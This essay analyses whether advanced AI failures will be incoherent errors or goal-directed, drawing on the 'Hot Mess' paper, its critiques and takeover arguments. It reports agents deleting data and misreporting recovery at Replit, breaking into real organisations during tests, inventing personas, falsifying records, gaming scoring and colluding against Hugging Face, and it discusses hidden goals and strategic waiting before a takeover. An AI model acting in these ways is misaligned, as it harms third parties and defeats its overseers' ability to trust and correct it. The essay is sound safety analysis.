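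Higher reasoning settings made the models more accurate, and made the errors of all except Sonnet 4 slightly less incoherent. Spontaneous long reasoning, by contrast, went with more incoherent errors. Both can be true because a higher setting gives a model more time on every question, while an unusually long run at a fixed setting may be a sign that the model is having difficulty. Hägele and colleagues guess that the extra time helps models go back and correct their mistakes, but the companies don't publish how the settings work.

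Averaging several answers had a much larger effect. The team collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. With E answers in a group, the variance fell to about 1/E of its original value and the bias stayed the same, as theory predicts. For example, if a model has a bias² of 0.01 and a variance of 0.03, its error-incoherence is 75%. Averaging three answers cuts the variance to 0.01 and the error-incoherence to 50%. Averaging thirty cuts them to 0.001 and about 9%.

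A company that ran many copies of a model and pooled their answers would have a more consistent system than any single copy. Pooling would remove random errors but leave the consistent ones, which could include an unintended goal. Hägele and colleagues note that pooling is impractical for many actions in the real world, since an email can't be averaged with other versions after an agent has sent it. The agent could still pool its copies' opinions before sending it.

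### A larger share of a smaller error

Suppose a weak model has a bias² of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a stronger successor has a bias² of 0.01 and a variance of 0.03. Total error falls tenfold, from 0.40 to 0.04, but error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, triples from 25% to 75%.

Few people would call the successor more of a mess, since it has less than a third of the old model's scattered error and a thirtieth of its consistent error. Its error-incoherence rose only because the consistent error shrank faster. The LessWrong critique gives a more extreme case, a model with a variance of a thousandth and a bias of a millionth. Its error-incoherence is at least 99.9%, but that gives its owner no reason to feel safer, since an almost faultless system might do great harm with its few errors. At the other extreme, a broken model that gives the same output to every question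 is perfectly coherent by this measure.

Critics mainly argue, correctly, that the danger from a system depends on what it can do and on what its remaining errors are about. A bias² of 0.01 might come from a misunderstanding of tax law or from a slight preference for escaping supervision, and the formula does not distinguish between the two.

Bias can also come from a lack of ability. A pupil who makes the same mistake in every long division is not trying to get wrong answers. The critique argues that the smaller networks in the artificial task were biased only in this harmless sense, so their improvement can't be used to predict what a superintelligence would want. The same distinction matters for the agents in METR's tests, which tended to fail the same tasks in every run. When an agent fails a task every time, its failures count entirely as bias, but the usual reason is surely that the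 task is too hard.

Low bias doesn't prove that an AI is safe either. An AI that was hiding an unintended goal would try to give its testers the answers they wanted, and its visible errors would be ordinary random ones, so it would look incoherent and friendly during testing. *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* criticises Anthropic's paper for assuming that there are no such systems. Sohl-Dickstein had recognised the problem in 2023, when he wrote that a subtly misaligned, supercoherent AI might seem cooperative until its interests and people's diverged. He thought an incoherent one would be obvious at every stage of its development. But the “Hot Mess” paper's measure alone can't distinguish a harmless, incoherent AI from one that hides its goal and also makes random errors.

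The critics have a weaker case on the scaling results. One critic first wrote that coherence had increased with model size in almost every experiment. Another LessWrong user, David Johnston, objected that the results were much less clear, since Sonnet 4 was more coherent than o3-mini and o4-mini on some tasks and less coherent on others. The critic conceded the point and now writes that coherence stayed the same or increased in most experiments. He is right that the paper's abstract emphasises the exceptions. For Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of general-knowledge questions and rose slightly in the hardest group.

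Hägele and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that language models are dynamical systems, meaning that each step depends on the state left by the previous one. Systems that optimise a fixed objective are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible dynamical systems, so they think it would take considerable effort to make an AI behave like one. The critique responds by quoting another of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.5, which wrote that systems able to write grammatical English are an equally small fraction. Language models can do so because developers trained them to. Coherence may well take effort, but AI companies are making that effort because they want agents that can finish long projects.

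Johnston also gave the best defence of the paper. Many takeover arguments assume that as AI improves, its abilities will carry over to new situations better than the values its developers tried to instil. If so, a powerful AI in an unfamiliar situation should pursue a wrong goal competently, and its failures should be consistent. Mostly random failures in a powerful AI would be evidence against this assumption. Johnston thought the direction of this evidence was fairly clear but its strength was unknown. He suggested that a well-calibrated version of the paper would have described the evidence as extremely weak, which seems about right for the models in question.

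### The revisions

A co-author of the paper replied to the critique soon after it appeared, agreeing that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and offering "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The co-author also acknowledged that some of the writing had overstated what the results implied, especially for superintelligence, and promised to revise both the paper and the blog post.

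Hägele and colleagues have changed "incoherence" to "error-incoherence" in their paper's abstract. In the blog post, they now claim that scale doesn't imply more coherent errors, where they used to claim that it doesn't imply supercoherence. They now call their results "a piece of evidence" about future failures, instead of "evidence". They have also replaced a general warning about unpredictable AI with an acknowledgment that, without well-defined targets, they can't measure much about open-ended goals or hidden objectives.

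The revisions to *The Hot Mess of AI* corrected the name of the measure more thoroughly than the inference from it. The abstract on the website of ICLR, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, says that the effect of scale depends on both the task and the experiment, while the abstract in the paper mentions only the experiment. Both abstracts still predict that future AIs will be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently, and both versions keep the subtitle about how misalignment scales.

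### What people mean by coherence

The quarrel went on for as long as it did partly because people use "coherence" for several different properties. The author's reply separated three of them: whether a model makes the same errors in repeated runs, how few errors it makes at all, and whether the errors within a single run are related to one another. The paper measures only the consistency between runs. (The evenness of a system's test scores, which another paper calls coherence, is different again.)

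The 2023 survey probably also mixed two meanings of coherence: having one simple goal and not working against oneself. A commenter on the LessWrong critique noticed that a single fixed utility function suggests an entity with one simple goal, such as a thermostat. It is hard to describe a woman with a career, three children and an interest in old coins that way, but her activities need not undermine one another. Someone who keeps making and breaking the same resolution, however, is working against himself. If raters had simplicity in mind, it is unsurprising that they judged cleverer creatures less coherent, because cleverer creatures can lead more complicated lives.

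Another commenter accepted that capable things can be badly organised. He agreed, for example, that Google is less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, though it is vastly more capable. He suggested distinguishing relative coherence, which is how well an entity's parts work together compared with how well they could, from absolute coherence, which is its ability to combine many efforts towards one result. Google may have lost some relative coherence while gaining a great deal of absolute coherence.

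A takeover would require absolute coherence, but the AI would not need a simple goal, an efficient organisation, or the same errors in every run. It could even vary its methods deliberately, as good poker players do. A player who always bluffs in the same situation will lose, so good play looks random from one hand to the next, although the player wants to win every hand. An experimenter would find a lot of variance in the player's bets but much less in the winnings over an evening.

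In principle, an AI could pick up a different goal at the start of each run and follow it single-mindedly, which would make it dangerous during every run. Johnston doubted that such a system would be stable, because an AI so weakly committed to its goal would be likely to pick another the next day and act erratically. This is plausible for a model without memory, but an agent that keeps written notes might pursue an accidental goal through a whole project because the goal was in its notes.

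### Evidence of consistent unintended goals

The experiments in *The Hot Mess of AI* had little chance of finding an unintended goal, because Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers. They explain this limit by dividing bias into two parts:

bias = deviation from the training objective + error in the training objective

The deviation is the average difference between what the model does and what its training rewards. The error in the objective is the difference between what the training rewards and what the developers wanted. The team believes the error in the objective was negligible in its tasks, since passing the unit tests was more or less what everyone wanted.

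In ordinary use, the risk that an AI consistently pursues the wrong goal may not be negligible. Suppose a company wants an assistant to solve its customers' problems but rewards it for their ratings. A weak assistant will fail in many ways. As it improves, it makes fewer random mistakes and gets closer to doing what the training rewards, which includes flattering people and hiding its failures from them. Eventually, most of its remaining errors come from consistently pursuing ratings, as the company trained it to do. Hägele and colleagues say they worry about this, and they conclude that reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers intended, deserves relatively more attention. People who fear an AI takeover could accept that conclusion without changing their minds.

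Researchers have seen consistent pursuit of the wrong goal on a small scale. Johnston describes an agent that was supposed to learn to collect a coin in a simple platform game but learned to travel to the right instead. It did this competently and reliably, so its failures had low variance and a clear direction. This shows that training can produce a stable, unintended goal in a system with very modest intelligence. The result may not carry over to language models, though, because a platform game offers few other goals to learn, while language models learn from text written for all kinds of human purposes.

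The evidence from newer language models is harder to classify. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded the scope of its task in almost half of its security test cases, which seems too often to be chance. But a habit of finishing the assigned job by any available means would explain this at least as well as a lasting goal of the model's own. The published rate also doesn't show whether the model overstepped in the same cases every time, so it can't be used to separate bias from variance.

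Research that Hägele and colleagues cite is mixed on whether models err consistently. Models with identical accuracy can disagree on 70% of individual predictions when only the random seed differs, which supports the "hot mess" view. Yet larger models tend to make more similar errors, even when they come from different companies, which makes it less effective to use one model to check another. The research agents that gave up their best ideas too early also failed in much the same ways on two companies' models. Sharing errors is different from sharing goals, but these results do show that a good deal of error stays consistent as models improve. An early AGI could therefore be predictably wrong about some things even if it had no hidden purpose.

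All the models in the paper date from 2025 or earlier, and agents can now work for much longer. A test more relevant to takeover would be to train models of several sizes on an objective with a deliberate flaw, then give them long tasks in which exploiting the flaw and doing the job properly lead to different results. If the larger models' errors were scattered, that would support the hot mess theory. If the errors clustered around the flaw, that would mean better models were turning their developers' mistakes into goals.

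## Harm by error, harm by overreach and deliberate takeover

A system can do harm by accident if it has no steady goal, or on purpose if it has the wrong goal. It can also do harm by taking actions people never allowed while working hard on exactly the task they gave it.

### Four routes to harm

Harmful incidents differ in what goal the system was pursuing and whether it would do the same thing if people ran it again.

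| Route | What the system is after | If people run it again | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | The assigned task | Usually a different result | An agent paying a bill for $1,400 enters $14,000 |
| Instability over a long task | The assigned task at first, then something else or nothing in particular | It goes wrong at another point, or not at all | After four days of tidying an archive, an agent has lost track of the order to leave the legal files alone, and deletes them |
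| Task overreach | The assigned task, by means nobody permitted | Similar conduct whenever the permitted way looks blocked | An agent whose program keeps failing its tests rewrites the tests |
| Takeover | Lasting control over people | The same aim, perhaps by other methods | An agent secretly copies itself to servers its owners can't reach, and prepares to seize control from there |

Hägele and colleagues give an example of instability in which an AI intends to run a nuclear power station but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down.

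Rerunning a system does not reliably distinguish error, overreach and deliberate takeover. An agent may overreach only when it gets stuck, so the same task can produce ten harmless runs and one break-in. A system planning a takeover might hide the plan in every run. Some plain errors recur every time, but they still count as errors here because the system was not aiming for the result.

Overreach and takeover can look alike from the outside because both may involve stolen passwords and false identities. They differ in purpose, since an agent that overreaches steals a password only to complete its task and has no use for it afterward.

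### The argument that errors matter more

People who expect an early AGI to be capable but unreliable often argue as follows.

1. An early AGI could not win a takeover.
2. It makes mistakes often.
3. People give it real authority anyway, over things like databases and payments.
4. So most of the harm from early AGI will come from error.

The first premise has good support if it means one system acting alone. Such a system would probably have serious gaps in its abilities, and small failures would add up over a long plan. The premise is weaker for large numbers of systems working together. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and data. They concluded that the agents had together achieved things that even a very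 long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone. The premise also covers only winning, and a system could kill many people in a fight with humanity even if it lost.

The same investigation unintentionally supports the second premise. The three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises to read more than a thousand very long records, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators took some time to notice. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of records. The investigators thought that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes. But mistakes do harm only if whoever is checking misses them, so failure rates in tests are a poor guide to how much damage agents do at work.

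It also shows how the third premise comes true. Wijk and colleagues knew from earlier work that the agents were unreliable, but used them because people could not have read so much in the time available. Many businesses will face the same choice. Still, people tend to start by handing over jobs where a mistake does little harm or is easy to undo, and if they do the same with agents, errors will be most common in those jobs. For example, a company that lets an agent edit its website may not let one operate a dam.

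Together, the premises make it likely that most harmful incidents will be errors, but they don't show that errors will cause most of the harm.

### Why frequency does not settle importance

Suppose that AI systems make 1,000 serious errors a year, at a cost of $10 million each. The total is $10 billion a year. Suppose also that there is a 0.1% chance each year of a takeover that kills all eight billion people. The expected number of deaths is

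0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000

or eight million a year, although in 999 years out of 1,000 nobody dies. For the errors to matter as much as this, a life would have to be worth only $1,250. At $10 million a life, which is close to what American regulators use, the expected loss from takeover is $80 trillion a year, or 8,000 times the cost of the errors. The errors would come out ahead only if the yearly chance of takeover were below about one in eight million.

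A person who accepts the first premise will object that the chance of takeover by an early AGI is zero, not 0.1%. That is a fair objection, but it needs a great deal of confidence. Someone who is 99.9% sure that an early AGI could not win has still left room for a 0.1% chance that it could. To get below one in eight million, they would have to be surer of a forecast about unfamiliar machines than people are of almost anything. (An AGI that could win might also never try, which lowers the figure, though hardly by a factor of thousands.)

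The better objection is that all the numbers are invented. Nobody has measured the yearly chance of a takeover, and with stakes this large, the expected harm depends almost entirely on that guess. If two people's guesses differ by a factor of a thousand, so will their estimates of the expected harm, and the calculation can't settle who is right. It shows only that we shouldn't compare the two dangers by counting incidents.

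The calculation also assumes that every error does the same modest amount of harm, when a few might do enormous harm. If one serious error in 100,000 set off an accident that killed ten million people, 1,000 serious errors a year would mean a 1% yearly chance of such an accident, and 100,000 expected deaths a year.

### Small faults and large accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow explained how a trivial fault can grow into a disaster. He thought two properties of a system made this likely. One is complexity, meaning that the parts affect one another in ways that neither the designers nor the operators expect. The other is tight coupling, meaning that each step follows quickly from the last with little slack, so a fault spreads before anyone can work out what is wrong.

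Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A valve stuck open, but a light in the control room led the operators to think it had closed. They then cut back the cooling water when the reactor needed more. Each fault was small, and the operators' decision made sense given what they could see. A university is also complex, but it is loosely coupled, so a problem in one department can usually wait a few days.

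Perrow called such accidents normal because he thought a system with both properties was bound to have some, however careful its staff. Extra safety devices did not always help, since each one added another part that could interact with the rest.

On this theory, the danger from an unreliable AI depends as much on what people connect it to as on how often it fails. A wrong figure in a report that an accountant will read next week is a nuisance, but the same figure could do far more damage at a bank where one agent approves loans, a second moves the money and a third adjusts the bank's investments, all within a few seconds. Adding AI to such a system also tends to tighten the coupling, because people use it largely for its speed. Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for, but Perrow's work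 gives reason to think such accidents could still be serious.

### Too weak to rule, strong enough to destroy

*Weak AGIs Kill Us First*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer yrimon, disputes the assumption behind the argument from errors that a system's intentions hardly matter if it can't win a takeover. yrimon argues that ruling the world takes far more ability than wrecking it, and gives the example of a limited system that can bribe people into starting a nuclear war.

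A system that could not survive a war would normally have no reason to start one, but yrimon thinks that fear of replacement could be a reason. An AI that wants a more powerful successor to share its goals must know how to instill them, which is the problem human developers face now. Until it can do that, every new model is a threat to it, much as new models are to people. If it does nothing, its successor will ignore its goals, so even a plan with a 1% chance of success is better than waiting. In the essay's mild version, one model asks all its users to lobby their politicians against the release of the next.

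The argument requires a system that cares what happens after it is replaced and has the same goal in all its copies. yrimon calls this global purposefulness and sees no particular reason to expect it soon, because developers train a model to pursue a goal within a single conversation, not across all of them. One reader of the essay also doubted that an AI would resist more capable successors merely because it was unsure of their goals. An assistant that cares only about its current task might help build its successor without considering the consequences.

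Another reader pointed out that an AI would not want to eliminate humanity before it had robots good enough to maintain its power supply. This is a strong reason for a clear-headed system to hold back, but a confused one might overlook it. An AI could be both hostile and unreliable, and its poor judgement could lead it to start an attack that a better strategist would see was hopeless. The flaws that make a takeover unlikely to succeed may therefore make a failed attempt more likely.

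### An error at Replit

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI agent from the coding company Replit. After nine days, the agent deleted the app's entire database of business contacts, during a freeze that was supposed to prevent such damage. According to Fortune (2025), the agent then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data by rolling the system back, but he recovered it himself. If he had believed the agent, he would have lost the data permanently.

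Deleting the contacts did not help build the app, so it was an error and not an attempt to finish the job by forbidden means. The agent could have slipped once or gradually lost track of its instructions over nine days, and only repeated runs of the same project could show which. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent as saying it had "panicked instead of thinking", but this does not help much, because a language model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

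The agent also had more authority than it needed. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible" (NDTV, 2025). *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a Spanish blog post, quotes a warning from the magazine Fast Company that people who build software this way may overestimate or misunderstand what the agents can do.

### Break-ins during tests

The incidents of 2026 are harder to classify. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations, three in total. The models were doing a standard exercise that required them to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of data. The instructions said that they had no internet access, but they did, because Anthropic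 and an outside testing firm had misunderstood each other.

Three models were involved, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that had the same name as the fictional target. In all four of these runs it eventually recognised that the company's systems were real, and it carried on.
- Mythos 5 published malicious code in a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it. The model had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
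- An unreleased research model broke into a company's application, concluded later that the target was real, and stopped.

Anthropic saw no evidence that any model was pursuing a goal of its own, and judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. It was judging its own products, but the account supports its conclusion about goals. Its conclusion about operational failure best fits the research model, whose break-in was an error that followed from a false statement by the testers. With Opus 4.7, the same error turned into overreach once the model knew the truth and kept going. Mythos 5 is in between. It held a false belief about where it was, but the belief was suspiciously convenient, since a random mistake would have been as likely to make it stop as to let it continue.

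The UK AI Security Institute deliberately connected its tests to the internet. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs.

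In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused. Scientific American reports that this was the clearest example AISI had seen of an agent keeping up potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions to do so. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

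AISI concluded that the agent did all this to complete its task. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) calls this "genie behavior", after the spirit that grants a wish in a way the wisher never intended. In some runs, a fault in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. In others, it overstepped even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly. The agent had no instruction to leave real people alone, and AISI could not establish how far it understood that they were real.

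Mythos 5's misconduct included a set of false identities that supported one another, which is not a random error. Someone who only compared results between runs might still attribute the misconduct to chance, because Mythos 5 did nothing of the kind in about four-fifths of its runs.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which agents must break into software by exploiting a specified flaw. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, where they took control of servers and obtained some private data.

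Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. However, the agents had read that the scoring would also check whether they had used the specified flaw, so they tried to learn how the scoring worked in order to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of finding clues about the scoring. Early accounts, including one in Fortune (2026), had instead said that the agents were looking for the answers to the test.

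OpenAI's version of the scoring had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers immediately and received full marks. The attack gained them nothing, and their overreach was based on a mistake.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. Others took part but objected to particular steps. One, for example, vetoed a plan to email a stranger for access because it would be manipulative. In the records that Wijk and colleagues searched, a handful of agents considered alerting a human, but none did. The agents also worked hard on ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records contained falsifications, mostly small, obvious trials. The agents' stated reasons for falsifying records concerned the automated scoring and hardly ever the people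 who might read them.

These findings about motive need some caution because they rest largely on the agents' written reasoning and on summaries of that reasoning by GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had misled them, and they noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour to several causes. The agents had learned to cheat for higher scores during training, which had rewarded some of that cheating. They rarely gave up, and they took on goals from one another without much suspicion. One agent stopped because it thought its next step was unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent wrote "GO". The test made all this worse because none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks,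 and that 22% made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

Much of this resembles the accidents Perrow described. In late May, one team at OpenAI had seen an agent using an improvised message board, but the managers who dealt with a related breakdown in early July did not know how much such messages mattered. They had the affected service rebuilt, which happened to erase the agents' messages, and restarted the tests. These tests lacked the monitoring that OpenAI used elsewhere, which the company says would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security.

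These cases can't show how common each route to harm is, because most come from hacking tests run with some of the usual safeguards switched off, or from organisations that searched their records for problems. Minor errors, such as a wrong figure in a spreadsheet, don't get published incident reports. But the cases are evidence that harm can come from something other than blunders or bids for power. Except at Replit, random error explains little of what the agents did, and there is no good evidence that any of them was aiming for lasting control.

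### Early power-seeking or badly designed tests

Some people read overreach as an early form of power-seeking. The agents in July collected passwords, computing power, inside information and allies, much as instrumental convergence predicts. OpenAI noticed that some of them had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were seeking whatever access might be useful to the group. *Weak AGIs Kill Us First* had suggested that copies of an AI would be more likely to develop a common purpose if they had a shared, continuous memory and could delegate work to one another. OpenAI had not given the July agents such a memory, but they made one themselves.

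Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote in a personal essay that, compared with the cheating of six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thinks that within another six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They could then draw newer models into it and weaken the systems meant to detect it. As the company handed them more of its work, the agents might gain control of the company, and with it the AI that governments and armies had come to rely on.

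The 50% figure is not measured on any defined scale, and the remaining steps may be the hardest. The July agents were not stealthy. On 4 July, similar agents had overloaded a shared service until it broke down. They also got in each other's way, and one that proposed a risky step gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Cotra replies that the agents were hardly trying to hide from people, and could have tried if they had been worried about human investigators instead of the automated scoring. They also got into Hugging Face despite their disorder, because hundreds of agents were making attempts and only a few had to succeed.

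A commenter on Cotra's essay proposed a simpler explanation: the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and communicating, hiding information or influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do so. That may well be right, but instrumental convergence is supposed to work in just this way, so the two explanations differ less than they seem to.

A clearer difference would be whether agents keep their power once they no longer need it for the task. The evidence on this is thin. One of the leading agents seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when it found no connection to the test, which suggests that it wanted access only to pass the test. But its run ended soon afterwards, which may be the real reason it did not go further. Several agents gave up their own chance of passing the test to get information for the others. That would be odd for an individual seeking power for itself,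 but not for a member of a group seeking power. After Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, agents broke further into OpenAI's own research systems, and Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to find out why.

The other reading is that people set impossible tasks, left security gaps and should have expected the result. Anthropic takes roughly this view of its own incidents, and OpenAI has some evidence for it. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, the model could be over a hundred times less likely to break into other systems when it ran with the instructions and software ChatGPT normally uses. If the same factor had applied in July, about seven agents would have attacked Hugging Face instead of 700. Most of the 700 joined after finding others already at work, so seven might never have formed a group.

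But this reading can't explain why Mythos 5 deceived people in runs where it had a permitted way to succeed, or why Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company it knew was real. Impossible tasks and vague instructions also occur outside tests. Managers set unreachable sales targets, and clients set software deadlines that nobody could meet.

Perrow's theory also needs a change before it fits these agents. The faults at Three Mile Island combined by chance, whereas the agents tried one route after another until they found a combination of weaknesses that worked. In doing so, they connected systems that engineers had meant to keep apart. Barriers that are good enough against accidents may therefore be too weak to stop an agent that is only trying to do its task.

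## How long an early stage would last, and whether its failures would be heeded

The agents that attacked Hugging Face did real damage but lost their access within days and gained nothing lasting. titotal, who expects the first AGIs to be a buggy mess, thinks many failures would come before any system could defeat humanity, and that people would learn enough from those failures to stay safe. Whether he is right depends on how long the period of failures lasts and what people do during it.

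### Four outcomes

titotal sorts AGIs by whether they want to take over the world and whether they could.

| | Does not want to take over | Wants to take over |
|---|---|---|
| Could not win | Flawed tool | Warning shot |
| Could win | Friendly superman | Human extinction |

A flawed tool may still kill people by accident or in the hands of a criminal, but it won't kill everyone. In the warning-shot box, a system attacks and loses. People then watch other systems more closely and spend more on safety research, so the next system faces stronger defences and is more likely to have acceptable goals. titotal thinks AI will stay in the top row for a very long time and doubts any AGI will ever reach the last box.

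Most of the incidents of 2026 have no obvious place in the grid. Agents attacked real organisations to finish a task but showed no sign of seeking lasting control. They would count as flawed tools, yet they alarmed people much as a failed takeover would, so a visible failure can warn people whether or not the system sought power.

titotal's main claim is that the ability needed to attempt a takeover is far below the ability needed to succeed. To make an attempt, a system has to slip out of its owners' control and form a plan. To succeed, it has to get every difficult step right against opponents who own the hardware. Unfinished test versions exist before finished ones, so he expects the first attackers to be versions barely good enough to escape.

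He illustrates this with invented odds, in which one system in a million is friendly and one in a billion could dominate the world. Nearly every system would then be hostile and weak, and even if only a small fraction rebelled openly, the whole world would be on alert. People would ban the design or regulate it heavily. In his example, the friendly share rises to one in a thousand in the next generation and to half in the one after that. The odds that a system could dominate the world stay at one in a billion, because better monitoring cancels out the extra computing power. People then use the friendly systems to guard against the rest.

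titotal doesn't claim that this story is likely, and its result comes almost entirely from the odds. If companies released 100 new designs a year and each was an independent draw, the first system able to dominate would take ten million years to appear on average. Anyone who accepts one in a billion has already accepted the conclusion.

Running 300 million copies of one model also counts as one draw, not 300 million independent ones, because if that design can win, so can every copy. This helps the defenders in one way, since catching one copy plotting would make people suspicious of all the others. The odds of a win are also unlikely to stay fixed as ability grows. If they rose tenfold with each generation, one in a billion would become one in ten after eight generations. So the argument holds only if defences improve at least as fast as the systems do.

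One critic told titotal that if an AI fails to destroy the world, people will build a more capable one. Titotal answered that what happens along the way affects the outcome. If a rogue AI had killed ten million people before anyone stopped it, he argued, the next one would face new laws, new security and perhaps a thousand equally powerful safe AIs.

### Whether a weak system would wait

Other commenters think the period of failures would be short, or that nobody would notice it. One noted how quickly Go programs overtook the best human players. The commenter also observed that few people do things that will get them jailed, and that even psychopaths, who don't care about the harm, wait until they expect to get away with it. A system with some foresight would also wait, and people might see no serious hostility until they could no longer stop it.

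Yudkowsky made a similar argument in a 2021 debate. He argued that an AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would do nothing suspicious, because it would expect its operators to catch it, whereas one that could hide everything would strike. The AI's behaviour would therefore change suddenly even if its ability to hide grew gradually.

But a system that waits for the right moment has to judge its chances well, and the agents of 2026 were bad at this. The agents at Hugging Face took a large risk for clues they didn't need. A system with equally poor judgement might attack too early or never notice its best opportunity.

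titotal also argues that waiting is dangerous for an AI. Suppose that each system pursues a fixed goal at any cost. A system that wants the world full of paperclips is then the enemy of one that wants staplers, and even of its own next version if the developers change its goal. It has to defeat humanity and then the other AIs. If all the AIs are equally likely to win that second fight, its chance of final success is

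S(t) = P(t) / N(t)

Here P(t) is the chance that an attack at time t would defeat humanity, and N(t) is the number of competing AIs. Suppose that P starts at 1% and doubles every year, while N starts at 1 and grows by half every year. After three years the system's chance is 8% divided by about 3.4, or 2.4%, so it gains by waiting. If instead P grows by half every year and N doubles, its chance after three years is 3.4% divided by 8, or about 0.4%. Its chance is then highest at the start, at 1%, so it should attack immediately.

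titotal calls this the kamikaze scenario and expects it to produce a stream of doomed attacks. The systems that improve most slowly have the most reason to attack early. In the same model, though, a system might stage a moderately deadly attack, or provoke a rival into one, so that frightened people slow down the development of its competitors. People would take this for a lucky warning when it was part of another system's plan.

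Competing AIs might also cooperate until humanity was out of the way. titotal doubts that such an alliance would last, because each member would gain by betraying the others first. The July agents cooperated readily, but they were all OpenAI's agents working on the same test, so their behavior is weak evidence about whether systems with incompatible goals would cooperate.

Competition could leave very little time. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a scenario in which a leading company's two strongest rivals are a month behind. The company finds that its best system has the wrong goals and tries to shut it down, but the system resists. With rivals so close, a system that waited a year for better odds of success would probably no longer be the strongest.

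All this applies only to systems that care about a fixed goal far into the future, and titotal himself doubts that developers will build many of these. Training keeps changing a system's goals, and a system without a fixed goal would have no reason to fear the next change. If he is right, takeover is less likely, but people will also see fewer failed attempts to learn from.

Another commenter questioned whether an early attack should reassure anyone. Suppose a system attacks with a 10% chance of success because it expects stronger AIs to stop it later. If those AIs are hostile too, people have very little time to use the warning, and if they are friendly, people would have been safe anyway. The argument holds if nothing can change which kind of AI comes next, but titotal hopes the warning would change that.

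### Gradual growth or a sudden jump

People will get more warnings if ability grows gradually. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave the best-known argument that it will. He expected somebody to build a slightly worse AGI first, because it is easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. That system would already transform the world, bringing almost as much economic growth and military power as the full version.

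Christiano made this testable by predicting that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now, so by this standard takeoff has not begun. He called his view a slow takeoff, but he expected it to last only a few years and thought people could easily mishandle it if they had not prepared.

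Yudkowsky agreed that a slightly worse version nearly always comes first, but denied that its effects would be only slightly smaller. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it could almost do so, but nobody had any use for it. His main evidence is human evolution. Chimpanzees have brains built much like ours, but they have nothing close to a tenth of our effect on the world.

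Christiano replied to the example of chimpanzees that engineers work directly on making AI useful, whereas evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill with technology. Qualities that people work on directly, he argued, tend to improve steadily. Yudkowsky still thinks evolution shows that a small design change can add a great deal of ability in many fields at once.

So far, general measures of AI ability have risen fairly steadily, which fits Christiano's view, but particular skills have sometimes improved much faster. On the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, the best model scored 0.5% in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and used fewer moves than the median human tester on most levels. These games, like Go, have fixed rules and quick results, so skills such as persuading governments or running a conspiracy may not improve as suddenly. Still, the jump shows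 that people can't count on a long period in which an AI is roughly as good as they are at a given skill.

A gradual takeoff can also speed up. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* explains a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which each AI helps to build the next. An early programming assistant might do 1% of the work, later systems 5% and then 50%, and an AGI all of it. Davidson gave even odds that the world would go from AI able to do 20% of all mental work to AI able to do all of it in under three years. He gave about a 10% chance that this would take less than three months and a 20% chance that it would take more than ten years, but said the figures were not robust.

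### How long the gap might last

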